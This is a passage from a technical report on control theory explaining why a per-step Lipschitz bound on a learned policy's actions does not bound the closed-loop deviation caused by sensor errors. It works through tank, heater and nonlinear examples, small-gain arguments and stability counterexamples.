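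Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use a stronger, exponential form. With a constant C of at least 1 and a decay factor ρ between 0 and 1, two runs with actions u(k) and u′(k) satisfy

|x(t+1) − x′(t+1)| ≤ Cρᵗ|x(1) − x′(1)| + the sum over k = 1, …, t of Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ|u(k) − u′(k)|.

So the difference between the actions at step k contributes Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ times its size. For the draining tank, C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, so the latest difference counts in full, one from 10 steps earlier counts for 35% of its size, and one from 44 steps earlier counts for 1%. If the actions never differ by more than 1, the contributions add up to at most C/(1 − ρ) = 10.

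The version with sup|d − d′| gives the same limit of 10 for a persistent difference. It also gives 10 for a difference of 1 at a single step, whereas the exponential form gives 1 at first and less at each later step.

When Simchowitz and colleagues apply the definition to a closed loop, u is an extra action added to the policy's own, and the constants C and ρ describe the plant and the policy together. In one of the paper's lemmas, two linear plants are each stable on their own, and each is paired with a linear policy that gives a stable loop with that plant but not with the other.

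A common way to prove the exponential form is to show that the loop is contracting, meaning that each step brings any two states closer by at least a fixed factor, in a suitable measure of distance. Tran and colleagues prove that for smooth systems in discrete time, contraction and exponential incremental stability are the same property. For systems with inputs, *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (2024) states that contraction implies incremental input-to-state stability, with the effect of the starting point decaying exponentially.

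### Invariant sets

An invariant set is a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside, under any allowed disturbance. For the draining tank with inputs of at most 1, the levels from −10 to 10 cm form an invariant set, because the highest level that can follow 10 is 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. The levels from −5 to 5 cm do not, because an input of 1 at 5 cm raises the level to 5.5 cm.

An invariant set can exist where ISS fails, because it covers only disturbances up to one size and runs that start inside the set, while ISS must cover every disturbance size and every starting state. The tank with the 2 cm valve limit is not input-to-state stable against rain. But if rain never changes the level by more than 1 cm per step, the set of levels from −2 to 2 cm is invariant, because a level in that range is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 cm from zero after the next step.

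Invariance does not imply a return to the target. In a tank with no leak, no rain and the valve stuck in its neutral position, the level never changes, so every set of levels is invariant. In their comfort-band certificate, Ziadi and colleagues claim invariance, so the temperatures need not settle at any particular value.

### The small-gain theorem

If one system drives another without feedback, their gains multiply, so a disturbance that passes through a gain of 2 and then a gain of 3 comes out at most 6 times as large. Sontag notes that any such chain of input-to-state stable systems is itself input-to-state stable. In a feedback loop, the output returns to the input, and stable parts do not guarantee a stable loop. Teel and colleagues observe that stable parts are not necessary either, since an unstable plant can be part of a stable loop.

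Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, showed that a gain of less than one around the open loop is enough to make the closed loop bounded. Zames wanted results that did not assume a linear or time-invariant system. The paper also gives a version for continuity instead of boundedness, which, like the incremental definitions, concerns differences between signals.

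*A Condition for the L∞-Stability of Feedback Systems* (1964) covers bounded inputs and outputs in a feedback loop with one memoryless element, whose output depends only on its present input. A fixed neural-network policy without memory is such an element.

The proof takes four lines. Let g be the plant's peak gain from action to state, and let the policy have Lipschitz constant L and output zero when the reading is zero. Assume the plant starts at rest and the sensor error is at most ε. Let ‖·‖ be the largest size of a signal over the first T steps.

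1. The plant's gain gives ‖x‖ ≤ g‖u‖.
2. The policy's Lipschitz constant gives ‖u‖ ≤ L‖x + d‖ ≤ L(‖x‖ + ε).
3. Together, ‖x‖ ≤ gL‖x‖ + gLε.
4. If gL < 1, then ‖x‖ ≤ gLε/(1 − gL).

Line 4 follows from line 3 by subtracting gL‖x‖ from both sides, which is valid because ‖x‖ is finite over finitely many steps. The result does not depend on T, so it holds for all time. If gL is 1 or more, line 3 puts no limit on ‖x‖.

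The draining tank, x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), has a gain of 10. If a policy with L = 0.05 controls its valve, the product of the gains around the loop is 0.5, and the theorem gives ‖x‖ ≤ 0.5ε/0.5 = ε. If the level starts away from the target, the offset after each step is at most 0.9|x| + 0.05(|x| + ε) = 0.95|x| + 0.05ε, where x is the offset before the step, so |x(t)| ≤ 0.95ᵗ|x(0)| + ε. With a sensor error of at most 1 cm, the level therefore stays within 1 cm of the target in the long run.

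Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994) extended the theorem to input-to-state stable systems whose gains are functions of signal size. The condition can then no longer use a product of two numbers, so, as Mironchenko states it, it applies one gain function after the other. A signal of any size r must be smaller than r, by some margin, after one pass around the loop.

### Why the policy's constant is not enough

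The theorem requires the plant's gain as well as the policy's, and their product must be below 1. With the same network and the same certified gain L = 0.05, the theorem gives a closed-loop bound for a plant with a gain of 10 but not for one with a gain of 30.

Some plants have no finite gain. The tank from the beginning of the report keeps whatever water the valve adds, so x⁺ = x + u. A plant that accumulates its input like this is called an integrator. A constant action of 0.01 raises the level by 1 cm in 100 steps and by 1 metre in 10,000. The gain is infinite because the level grows without limit even when the action stays this small.

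An unstable plant such as x⁺ = 1.1x + u responds even more strongly. A single action of 0.01 takes the state past 1 within 50 steps. According to Teel and colleagues, a linear system's gain is finite if and only if all its natural motions die out.

With an infinite plant gain, no positive L satisfies gL < 1, so only a policy that never reacts to its reading would meet the condition. Yet the policy u = −0.5y holds the integrating tank within ε of its target, as the earlier calculation showed. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and many good loops fail it. To apply the theorem to such plants, engineers first rewrite the loop by grouping the plant with a known stabilising controller so that the combination has finite gain.

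The theorem is conservative because it uses only the sizes of signals, not their signs. On the draining tank, the policies u = 0.05y and u = −0.05y have the same Lipschitz constant L, so a bound that depends on the policy only through L must hold for both. The first policy reacts in the wrong direction, adding water when the level is high, and a constant sensor error of ε eventually moves the level by exactly ε. The same error moves the level by only ε/3 under the second policy, which reacts in the right direction.

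Relaxing the condition would require knowing more about the policy. At L = 0.1 the product is exactly 1, and the policy u = 0.1y turns the draining tank's dynamics into x⁺ = x + 0.1d, so a constant sensor error d moves the level without limit. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* proves a similar general result for energy gains. With a suitably modified definition of gain, the condition is necessary and sufficient for the loop to remain stable under every nonlinear, time-varying perturbation of a given size.

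### Every guarantee is for a particular disturbance channel

A disturbance channel is where a disturbance enters the loop. Teel and colleagues draw the standard feedback loop with two separate inputs, one in front of each component. For a controlled plant, sensor error enters in front of the policy and load disturbance enters in front of the plant. The loop can amplify one much more than the other.

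Adding a load disturbance w to the draining tank changes line 1 of the proof to ‖x‖ ≤ g(‖u‖ + ‖w‖). The remaining lines then lead to

‖x‖ ≤ (gLε + g‖w‖)/(1 − gL),

which for g = 10 and L = 0.05 is ε + 20‖w‖. The bound for a load disturbance is 20 times the bound for a sensor error of the same size. Someone who quoted the sensor figure as the loop's general robustness would underestimate the possible effect of rain by that factor.

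The table shows the exact long-run effects of disturbances on this tank's level, in centimetres, under five policies. Each disturbance is at most 1 cm, or 1 cm per step for the load.

| Policy | Resulting loop | gL | Largest effect of sensor error | Largest effect of load disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 0.9x + w | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| u = 0.05y | 0.95x + 0.05d + w | 0.5 | 1 | 20 |
| u = −0.05y | 0.85x − 0.05d + w | 0.5 | 0.33 | 6.7 |
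| u = −0.5y | 0.4x − 0.5d + w | 5 | 0.83 | 1.7 |
| u = −y | −0.1x − d + w | 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The policy that does nothing is unaffected by sensor error, so a designer who looked only at the sensor column would pick it. But it does not counteract the effect of rain on the tank. Among the three policies that react in the right direction, a stronger reaction reduces the effect of the load and increases the effect of sensor error.

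In a nonlinear loop, a bound can exist for one channel and not for the other. The integrating tank with the 2 cm valve limit has no bound for rain of 3 cm per step, but it is input-to-state stable against sensor error of any size, with γ(s) = s. A constant error of ε shifts the level by ε, as it did without the valve limit, and the policy still brings the water back from any level further off target. The valve limit does no harm here because it also limits how far a wrong reading can move the water in each step.

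The sensor channel covers outdated readings as well as inaccurate ones. Mironchenko writes the loop as ẋ = f(x, k(x + e)), where k is the feedback rule and e is the measurement error, and uses this form to decide how often a controller needs a new reading. While the controller keeps using an old reading, e is the old state minus the present one. If the loop is input-to-state stable with respect to e, the controller can wait until e becomes too large relative to the present state before reading the sensor again, and the state still converges to its target.

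Results on controller design also treat each disturbance channel separately. In *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input-to-State Stabilization*, Malisoff, Rifford and Sontag (2004) construct feedback rules that make a broad class of plants input-to-state stable with respect to actuator errors (errors in carrying out the command). For observation noise, they claim only that the same rules tolerate small amounts.

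## Linear loops where the action certificate misleads

An action certificate limits the harm a wrong reading can do at each step, but it does not necessarily limit the total harm. The mistaken argument that it does would run as follows for the draining tank, x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), whose gain from action to level is 10.

1. At every state, a sensor error of at most ε changes the action by at most U.
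2. If every action changes by at most U, the level changes by at most 10U.
3. By statement 1, the actions in a tank with a faulty sensor never differ by more than U from those in an identical tank with an exact sensor.
4. By statement 2, the two levels never differ by more than 10U.

Statements 1 and 2 are true, and statement 4 would follow if statement 3 were true. But statement 3 does not follow from statement 1, because statement 1 compares two actions at the same state, and the two tanks are at different levels after the first wrong action.

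### The part of the action change that the certificate leaves out

Let x be the state of the clean plant and x′ the state of the disturbed one at the same step. The difference between their actions is

π(x′ + d) − π(x) = [π(x′ + d) − π(x′)] + [π(x′) − π(x)].

This holds for any policy, because the right-hand side only subtracts π(x′) and adds it back. The first bracket is the effect of the wrong reading at the disturbed plant's state. The certificate bounds this effect by U if it covers x′. The second bracket is feedback, the policy's reaction to the plant having moved, and no per-step certificate covers it. Its maximum size depends on the distance between x′ and x, which the argument was supposed to bound.

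For a linear plant x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) with the policy u = −ky, the difference z = x′ − x obeys

z(t+1) = (a − k)z(t) − kd(t).

The first bracket is the term −kd. The second bracket, −kz, combines with the plant's az to give (a − k)z, so the factor a − k determines whether earlier differences fade or grow.

*Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) uses the same equation for plants with several states, z(t+1) = A_cl z(t) + Be(t), to bound z, the plant's deviation from a reference trajectory. The action error is e, B describes how actions enter the plant, and A_cl is the closed-loop matrix. The bound on z is a constant times the bound on e, and the constant has to be calculated from A_cl and B.

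Statement 3 would be true if someone recorded the actions computed for the clean plant, errors included, and replayed them on the disturbed one, because the second bracket would then be missing. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) relies on a similar cancellation. It compares a randomly disturbed run with a companion run that receives the same actions, so the feedback cancels and the difference between the runs evolves by the plant's own dynamics. A controller with a faulty sensor computes each action from the disturbed plant, so it has no such companion run.

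### Two policies with one certificate

Suppose the draining tank has either the policy u = 0.2y or the policy u = −0.2y. In both cases a reading error of ε changes the action by at most 0.2ε, so the two certificates are identical, and the mistaken argument puts both levels within 2ε of the target. The two loops are

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + 0.2d(t) and x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) − 0.2d(t).

Both tanks start on target, with a sensor that reads a constant 1 cm too high. Under u = −0.2y, the level falls to 0.2 cm below target, then 0.34 cm, and settles at 0.67 cm below. As the level falls, the second bracket comes to cancel two thirds of the first.

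Under u = 0.2y the level rises to 0.2 cm, 0.42 cm, then 0.66 cm. It passes the supposed limit of 2 cm at the eighth step, and in a tall enough tank it would be 2.3 metres above target after 50 steps. The certificate is correct throughout, since the wrong reading never changes an action by more than 0.2 cm. But by the tenth step the second bracket is 0.64 cm, more than three times the certified part, and it acts in the same direction.

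At a slope of 0.05, the sign of the policy changed the effect of sensor error by only a factor of three, but at 0.2 it determines whether there is a bound. The small-gain theorem cannot show which policy has a bound, because the product of the gains is 2 for both.

In practice an engineer would soon reject u = 0.2y, because any small offset grows in its closed loop even when the sensor is exact. Åström's lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020) list instability first among the drawbacks of feedback. A certificate that depends only on how strongly the policy reacts cannot rule out instability. One might hope the certificate becomes informative once someone has checked that the nominal loop is stable.

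### When the smallest action bound goes with the largest deviation

Now take a plant that drifts away from its target by itself, x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + u(t), with the policy u = −ky. The loop is

x(t+1) = (1.05 − k)x(t) − kd(t).

For k between 0.05 and 1.05, the deviation caused by errors of at most ε can approach kε/(k − 0.05) but never exceeds it. The table gives the largest possible deviations for ε = 1 when the loop starts on target.

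| k | Certified action change | Largest deviation within 10 steps | Within 100 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 5.0 | no limit |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 3.8 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The policies with k = 0.06, 0.15 and 0.55 all give stable loops. Ranking them by their certificates puts k = 0.06 first, although it allows more than five times the deviation of k = 0.55. At k = 0.05 the policy exactly cancels the plant's drift but does nothing more to bring the plant back, so a constant sensor error moves the state by another 0.05 at every step, without limit.

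A small k shrinks both brackets, but on this plant the second bracket keeps the state near its target. Suppose the sensor reads a constant 1 too low. With k = 0.06, the state settles at 6, where the drift adds 0.3 per step and the policy, acting on a reading of 5, removes 0.3. The clean plant's action is zero, so the two plants' actions end up differing by 0.3, five times the certified amount. With k = 0.55, the state settles at 1.1 and the actions differ by 0.055, a tenth of the certified amount.

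A short test would have supported the wrong ranking. Within the first 10 steps, the policies with smaller certificates allow smaller deviations, and the order fully reverses only after 27 steps. Learned policies can also become unstable too late for a short test to detect. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, remark that many trained policies earn a perfect reward over the length of a training run but become unstable when the simulation continues.

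A larger k is safer only up to k = 1.05, where the deviation reaches its minimum of 1.05ε. Beyond that, the policy overcorrects and the deviation grows, until at k = 2.05 there is no bound.

Experiments with neural networks have similarly found that an intermediate Lipschitz bound works best. Barbara and colleagues expected policies with smaller bounds to be more robust, and on the pendulum they were, over most of the range tested. But the closed loop performed worse with a bound of 3 than with a bound of 4. They attribute this to the best policy's sharp switches, which a very smooth network cannot reproduce. Another possible reason is that an upright pendulum, like the linear plant, is unstable, so holding it up requires a certain minimum reaction from the controller.

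The ranking error also appears in the literature, though in a paper's wording rather than its theorems. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of setting some of a policy network's weights to zero. It proves that this can only lower a certain upper bound on the reward lost to sensor attacks, because the bound is proportional to a product of the sizes of the layers' weights. The abstract makes the stronger claim that "pruning never makes the policy less robust", but the true loss can rise while an upper bound on it falls. If pruning turned u = −0.55y into u = −0.06y on the drifting plant, the certified action change would fall by a factor of nine, while the largest deviation would rise from 1.1ε to 6ε.

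Pedley and colleagues found the best results at moderate levels of pruning in experiments on three simulated robots, so their data do not support pruning without limit. Their theory also includes a separate term for the performance lost to pruning. In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) constrain a policy's Lipschitz constant to make it robust, but they are more careful and acknowledge that a policy with a large constant is not necessarily fragile.

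Any policy that stabilises an unstable plant must also pass some sensor error on to its actions. *Fundamental limitations for control of unstable SISO plants* (Havre and Skogestad, 1997) calculates the minimum gain from sensor error to action for linear controllers. In its example, the plant's state grows as e¹⁰ᵗ without control, and the energy gain is at least 20. If the actions must stay below 1, the sensor error therefore cannot exceed 0.05. *Control Limitations for Unstable Plants* (Skogestad, Havre and Larsson, 2002) adds that stabilisation may be impossible if noise or disturbances require more action than the actuator can deliver.

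The same calculation for x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + u(t) gives a minimum of 1.05² − 1 = 0.1025, which the policy with k ≈ 0.098 attains. The certificate for k = 0.06 can be well below this minimum, as it is here, because it holds the state fixed, while the minimum applies to the actions of the running loop. In the running loop, a constant error of 1 changes that policy's action by 0.3, as calculated above.

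### A smaller action bound at the cost of the load

In the ranking example, a smaller reaction made the sensor error itself more harmful. On an integrating tank it makes no difference to a persistent sensor error, and the harm appears in the other disturbance channel. With rain or other load w of at most w̄ per step, the tank with the policy u = −ky obeys

x(t+1) = (1 − k)x(t) − kd(t) + w(t).

For k between 0 and 1, the level stays within ε + w̄/k of the target in the long run. The sensor term, ε, does not depend on k because a wrong reading moves the level by at most kε per step and the policy removes a fraction k of any offset per step, so the factors of k cancel.

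Suppose a designer lowers k from 0.1 to 0.01. The certified action change falls tenfold, from 0.1ε to 0.01ε. The sensor term remains ε, but the load term rises tenfold, from 10w̄ to 100w̄. If the sensor error is at most 1 cm and rain adds at most 0.1 cm per step, the bound on the level rises from 2 cm to 11 cm.

Lowering k helps against errors that change quickly. If the sensor error is independent random noise, the standard deviation it causes in the level falls by a factor of about three. A constant bias takes about 230 steps instead of 22 to produce 90% of its final effect, but if it lasts as long as the plant runs, it has time to produce the full effect.

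Standard control theory has formulas for this trade-off. Åström and *Controller Design*, a textbook chapter on PID control, both write P for the amplification of a signal by the plant and C for its amplification by the controller. In a loop that reacts in the right direction, and leaving out minus signs, the amplifications are

- P/(1 + PC) from load disturbance to state,
- PC/(1 + PC) from sensor error to state,
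- C/(1 + PC) from sensor error to action.

P and C generally depend on how fast the signal oscillates, but for constant signals they are plain numbers. The draining tank has P = 10, so with C = 0.5 the first two formulas give 1.7 and 0.83, as in the earlier table for that tank. An integrating tank has an infinite P for constant signals, so the sensor formula gives 1 whatever the policy, and the load formula gives 1/C, which is the 1/k in the bound.

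For a linear policy, the certified action change is Cε, which is the last formula without its denominator. It gives the open-loop sensitivity of the actions, so it does not depend on the plant, P.

A low k may still be the right choice. *Controller Design* describes surge tanks, which smooth out variations in flow between processes. Their level is supposed to fluctuate, so engineers commonly give them a weak controller that reacts more strongly only near the top and bottom. The tank's purpose and its room for 11 cm of movement justify the weak controller here.

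Åström also gives an example in which the closed loop responds well to sensor error but not to a load disturbance. The plant is unstable, and the controller, which has memory, contains a factor that exactly cancels the plant's instability in the product PC. By the formulas, the responses of the action and the output to sensor error are both bounded, but a constant load disturbance makes the output grow without limit. Åström uses the example to warn that a single good-looking response may be strongly misleading.

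### The order of the errors

In the first tank, a constant sensor error moved the level three times as far as an alternating one of the same size. In other loops the order of the errors matters far more. Consider a heater that warms water flowing through a pipe. The outlet temperature, as a deviation from its target, depends only on the latest setting, so x(t+1) = u(t). The reading reaches the policy one step late, and the policy is u(t) = −0.9801y(t−1). With e(t) for the change in action caused directly by the sensor error,

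x(t+1) = −0.9801x(t−1) + e(t), where |e(t)| ≤ U.

A single deviation of 1 degree becomes −0.98 degrees after two steps and +0.96 degrees after four. The loop is stable, but it oscillates with a period of four steps, and its amplitude shrinks by only 2% every two steps.

If every e(t) equals U, each contribution nearly cancels the one from two steps before, and the temperature settles at 0.505U. If the sign of e(t) is random at each step, the temperature has a standard deviation of about 5.0U. If e(t) follows the loop's own rhythm, two steps up and two steps down, all the contributions add up:

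U(1 + 0.9801 + 0.9801² + …) = U/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50.3U.

Every action error in these cases has size exactly U, so a certificate of U is as tight as possible for all of them, even though the largest deviation is about 100 times the smallest.

Testing with random errors is unlikely to find the worst sequence. When the signs of the errors are random, even half the maximum deviation is about five standard deviations out, and its probability at any given step is below one in a million. Wang and colleagues instead construct a sequence that pushes the state as far as possible at a chosen time T. They choose the sign of each earlier error so that all the errors' effects on the state at T add in the same direction. On a simulated cart-pole system, such a sequence moved the pole six times as far as the worst of a million random steps.

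Searching for the worst error at each step separately does no better than chance here. Barbara and colleagues distinguish this simpler attack, which maximises the change in action at each step, from one that optimises the whole sequence of errors against the final reward. Researchers commonly use the simpler attack when they do not know the plant or cannot differentiate through it. For the heater, readings that are ε too high and ε too low change the action equally, so the simpler attack's objective does not distinguish between them. The attack could well return a constant error, which is nearly harmless.

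The factor of 50.3 is the loop's peak gain, the measure that *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) also uses for sensor attacks. For a linear loop with one input and one output, it is the sum of the absolute values of the loop's response to a single unit error. Neither U nor the policy's slope of 0.9801 indicates its size. With the same slope and no delay in the reading, the loop would be x(t+1) = −0.9801x(t) + e(t), and its worst error sequence would alternate in sign at every step, so a designer who guarded against one loop's worst sequence could miss the other's.

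### Coupled states

In a plant with several states, an action error may enter at one place and do its damage at another. Suppose a wide upper tank drains into a narrow lower one, and the upper tank has 200 times the area of the lower. A policy reads the upper level and sets the inlet of the upper tank. Let x₂ be the upper offset and x₁ the lower. With suitable drains, the closed loop is

x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t) + 10x₂(t),
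x₂(t+1) = 0.9x₂(t) + e(t).

The matrix for this system is [[0.9, 10], [0, 0.9]]. Both diagonal entries are 0.9, the same decay factor as in the single draining tank, where an error of U moves the level by at most 10U. Here a constant e = U raises the upper level by 10U. The upper tank then adds 100U to the lower level at every step, so the lower level rises to 100U/0.1 = 1,000U, where its own drain removes 100U per step.

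Suppose levels are measured in centimetres, the upper tank loses 5% of any offset per step without control, and the policy is u = −0.05y. The factor of 0.9 is then 0.95 − 0.05. A sensor that reads 1 cm low changes the action by only 0.05 cm, but it raises the upper tank by 0.5 cm and the lower one by 50 cm.

If the same error U entered at the lower tank's inlet instead, the lower level would move by at most 10U, a hundredth as much as before, although the matrix and the certificate would be unchanged. The bound therefore depends on where the action enters as well as on how quickly the loop settles.

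The coupling also amplifies a single error. If e equals U at one step and zero afterwards, the upper offset starts at U and fades, but the lower level climbs for about 10 steps to a peak of 38.7U. Ahiyevich, Parsegov and Shcherbakov (2018) bound the height of such excursions in *Upper Bounds on Peaks in Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, and note that stable linear systems are known to deviate considerably from rest before they settle. Knowing that every part of the loop decays by 10% per step is therefore not enough to determine how far the loop will first move from rest.

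Stronger coupling in a plant can be useful, since it may be what lets the controller influence a distant state. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) finds that making the state of a simulated plant easier to control improved performance under sensor attack, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, the harm from the plant's integrator amplifying disturbances outweighed the benefit of easier control.

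### Every stable linear loop has some finite bound

A defender of the certificate could reply that most of these loops are stable, and that a stable linear loop has a finite gain G from action error to state. An action error of at most U then causes a state deviation of at most GU. So for linear loops, a certificate and a proof of stability together establish that a closed-loop bound exists.

That is correct, but U does not determine G. For the loop x(t+1) = ax(t) + e(t), G is 1/(1 − |a|), which is 10 for a = 0.9, 100 for a = 0.99 and 10,000 for a = 0.9999. All three loops are stable, and with U = 0.1 cm their bounds on the level are 1 cm, 10 cm and 10 metres. For any tank height, some stable loop with the same certificate will overflow the tank.

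*Identification of nonlinear controllers from data* (2013) shows the same dependence in a study of how closely a learned controller must match a stabilising one for the loop to remain stable. The permitted error depends on how strongly the plant reacts and on how well the original controller stabilises it, so no single tolerance would suit every plant.

Once the closed loop is known, G is easy to compute with the same sum as for the heater, continued until the remainder is negligible. *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems* (Balakrishnan and Boyd, 1992) gives upper and lower bounds on that remainder, so the sum can be computed to any desired accuracy. For the heater, the first 1,000 steps give the gain to within 0.003.

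The loop's frequency response, which is how much it amplifies a steady oscillation at each frequency, also limits G. According to *Comparison of peak and RMS gains for discrete-time systems* (1987), a loop can have a small response at every frequency and still greatly amplify a signal's peaks. But with n states, the peak gain is at most 2n + 1 times the largest frequency response. The heater's loop has two states and a largest frequency response of 50.3, so this limit is about 251, five times the true value.

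All of these calculations start from the plant and the policy together and multiply by U only at the end, so it matters how a designer reduces U. Halving the sensor error halves U without changing the loop, so in every stable linear loop it also halves the bound on the deviation that sensor error can cause. A flatter policy may also halve U, but it changes G too. On the drifting plant, reducing k from 0.12 to 0.06 halves the certified action change but raises the largest deviation from 1.7ε to 6ε.

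## Nonlinear loops that a small sensor error can destabilise

In a stable linear loop, a bounded action error can move the state only a bounded distance. This may not hold for a nonlinear loop. Even if the loop returns to its target from every starting state when the sensor is exact, a small sensor error can make its state grow without limit.

### A pull that weakens with distance

Take the plant ẋ = x + u, which drifts away from its target by itself, and the policy

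π(y) = −y − y/(1 + y²).

The first term cancels the drift and the second pulls the state back. The policy is steepest at zero, where its slope is −2, so L = 2 and 2ε is a valid certificate at every state.

With an exact sensor the loop is ẋ = −x/(1 + x²), and the state moves towards zero from any starting point. Its speed is highest at x = 1, where it is 0.5, and falls to about 1/x for large x. The state therefore takes about 52 time units to get from 10 to 1, and about 5,000 to get from 100 to 1.

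With a sensor error d, the loop becomes

ẋ = −d − (x + d)/(1 + (x + d)²).

The policy's estimate of the drift is now off by the same amount, d, at every state. An error of −0.1 adds 0.1 to the rate of change of x, and beyond about x = 10 the pull is weaker than that. The table gives the rate of change of x, which is positive when x is increasing.

| State x | Exact sensor | d = −0.1 | d = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
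| 0 | 0 | 0.199 | 1.041 |
| 1.6 | −0.449 | −0.362 | 0.100 |
| 5 | −0.192 | −0.096 | 0.384 |
| 9 | −0.110 | −0.011 | 0.483 |
| 11 | −0.090 | 0.009 | 0.505 |
| 20 | −0.050 | 0.050 | 0.549 |
| 100 | −0.010 | 0.090 | 0.590 |

Under an error of −0.1, a run that starts at 9 settles at 0.2, while a run that starts at 11 grows for ever. Under an error of −0.6, the state grows from every start, because the pull never exceeds 0.5. Reducing the size of the error, ε, moves the threshold for runaway growth out to about 1/ε, but any error can still cause such growth if the state starts far enough out. The loop is therefore not input-to-state stable with respect to sensor error. In Sontag's earlier example with the arctangent, the pull keeps its strength far from zero, so only an input above 1.57 could cause runaway growth.

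The linear policy u = −2y has the same Lipschitz constant and the same certificate. Its loop, ẋ = −x − 2d, ends up within 2ε of the target from every starting state. A sensor error of size ε changes the linear policy's action by 2ε at every state, and the nonlinear policy's action by at most 2ε. At x = 20, an error of −0.1 changes the nonlinear policy's action by half as much as the linear policy's. A test near the target would not distinguish the two policies either, because both loops behave like ẋ = −x − 2d there.

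The same policy gives the same thresholds when the plant instead moves in short discrete steps, x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1(x(t) + u(t)).

Runaway growth can also occur with a linear policy if the plant is nonlinear. Sontag describes a robot arm that rotates and also slides in and out. Its controller sets the torque and the force in proportion to the velocities and the position errors, so a given sensor error changes the action by the same amount at every state. The arm settles at any constant reference position, but some bounded, time-varying references make its motion grow without limit, which Sontag calls "nonlinear resonance". An error in the position sensor affects this controller exactly as a change in the reference does, so a bounded sensor error can have the same effect.

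### Errors that die away

In the loop with the weakening pull, an error that dies away quickly has little effect. The distance from the target never grows faster than 2|d|, so it cannot exceed the starting distance plus twice the accumulated error. Control theorists call this kind of bound integral input-to-state stability, and the robot arm has one too. The bound does not help when a gauge always reads 0.1 too low, because the accumulated error then grows without limit.

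In other loops, as in Mironchenko's earlier example, even a vanishing disturbance is enough. Teel and Hespanha (2004), in *Examples of GES systems that can be driven to infinity*, construct loops that are globally exponentially stable (GES), which means that every undisturbed run approaches the target at least as fast as a decaying exponential. Their example in discrete time has two states:

x₁(t+1) = h(x₁(t)x₂(t)) · x₁(t),
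x₂(t+1) = d(t).

The function h is continuous, never exceeds 2 in absolute value, and satisfies h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 2. One such function is h(s) = 4s/(1 + s²). From any starting state, without a disturbance, x₂ is zero after one step and x₁ is zero after two.

If the system starts at x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0.01, their product is 1, so x₁ doubles to 200. A disturbance of 0.005 halves x₂, and the product is 1 again. If the disturbance keeps halving, x₁ keeps doubling. After 10 steps, x₁ is 102,400 and the latest disturbance is below 0.00001. Even if this continues forever, the disturbances add up to only 0.01, and a larger initial x₁ would require an even smaller total.

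The disturbance in that example acts directly on x₂, but a sensor error can have the same effect. Let x₂ be the level in a tank without a drain, with x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + u(t), and let the policy be u = −y, where y is the sensor's reading of x₂. If the reading is off by d(t), the next level is −d(t), so a sensor that reads 0.005 too low, then 0.0025 too low, and so on, drives x₁ to infinity. The policy's Lipschitz constant is 1, and its certificate is ε at every state.

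This happens because the plant keeps getting more sensitive to x₂ as x₁ grows. At x₁ = 100, raising x₂ from 0 to 0.01 changes the next x₁ from 0 to 200. At x₁ = 10,000, raising x₂ from 0 to 0.0001 changes the next x₁ from 0 to 20,000. Requiring a loop to be Lipschitz and to converge exponentially would exclude both examples, since each has only one of these properties. The loop with the weakening pull has a Lipschitz rate of change, and this loop converges exponentially.

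Teel and Hespanha also apply their example to controllers that use an observer, a program that estimates the state from incomplete readings. Designers often build the observer and the policy separately and rely on the estimation error decaying exponentially. The example implies that exponential decay is not enough in general, even if the policy works perfectly when given the true state. In 2004 Teel and Hespanha left open whether such loops always stay bounded when the disturbance decays fast enough.

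Astolfi (2007), in *A Remark on an Example By Teel–Hespanha With Applications to Cascaded Systems*, argues that the unstable behaviour may be nongeneric, meaning that it arises only from exceptional combinations of starting state and disturbance, and that simulations may not detect it. A guarantee against every allowed error still has to cover those combinations. In the loop with the weakening pull, the state grows without limit from every start above 10 under every constant error of −0.1 or lower, so the instability does not depend on an exceptional combination.

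### A certificate that holds only where someone computed it

So far the same certificate has applied at every state. Many policies have no such uniform bound, because they react more steeply further from the target. One example is the policy π(y) = −y³ − y on the plant ẋ = x³ + u. With an exact sensor, the cubic terms cancel and the loop is ẋ = −x, which decays exponentially to zero from any starting state.

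Suppose the sensor error ε is at most 0.01. For states x between −1 and 1, a wrong reading changes the action by at most 0.0403, so a certificate computed on this region gives a small, correct bound. But the change grows roughly as 3x²ε, and near x = 33.3 it is about 33.

That is also where the loop fails. A constant error of −0.01 gives

ẋ ≈ 0.03x² − x + 0.01.

When the state is below about 33.3, the linear term dominates and the state settles near 0.01. Above 33.3, the quadratic term dominates, and because it grows faster than the linear term, the state reaches infinity in finite time, about 1.8 time units from a start of 40. With an exact sensor, the state would have fallen from 40 to 1 in 3.7 time units.

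The steeper policy π(y) = −2y³ − y removes the problem. It more than cancels the plant's cubic term, and from every start the state eventually stays within 4.9ε of the target. Yet at x = 33.3 a wrong reading now changes the action by about 67 instead of 33. Far from the target, a wrong reading changes the action nearly twice as much under the policy that has a closed-loop bound as under the one that doesn't.

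### Limited actuators

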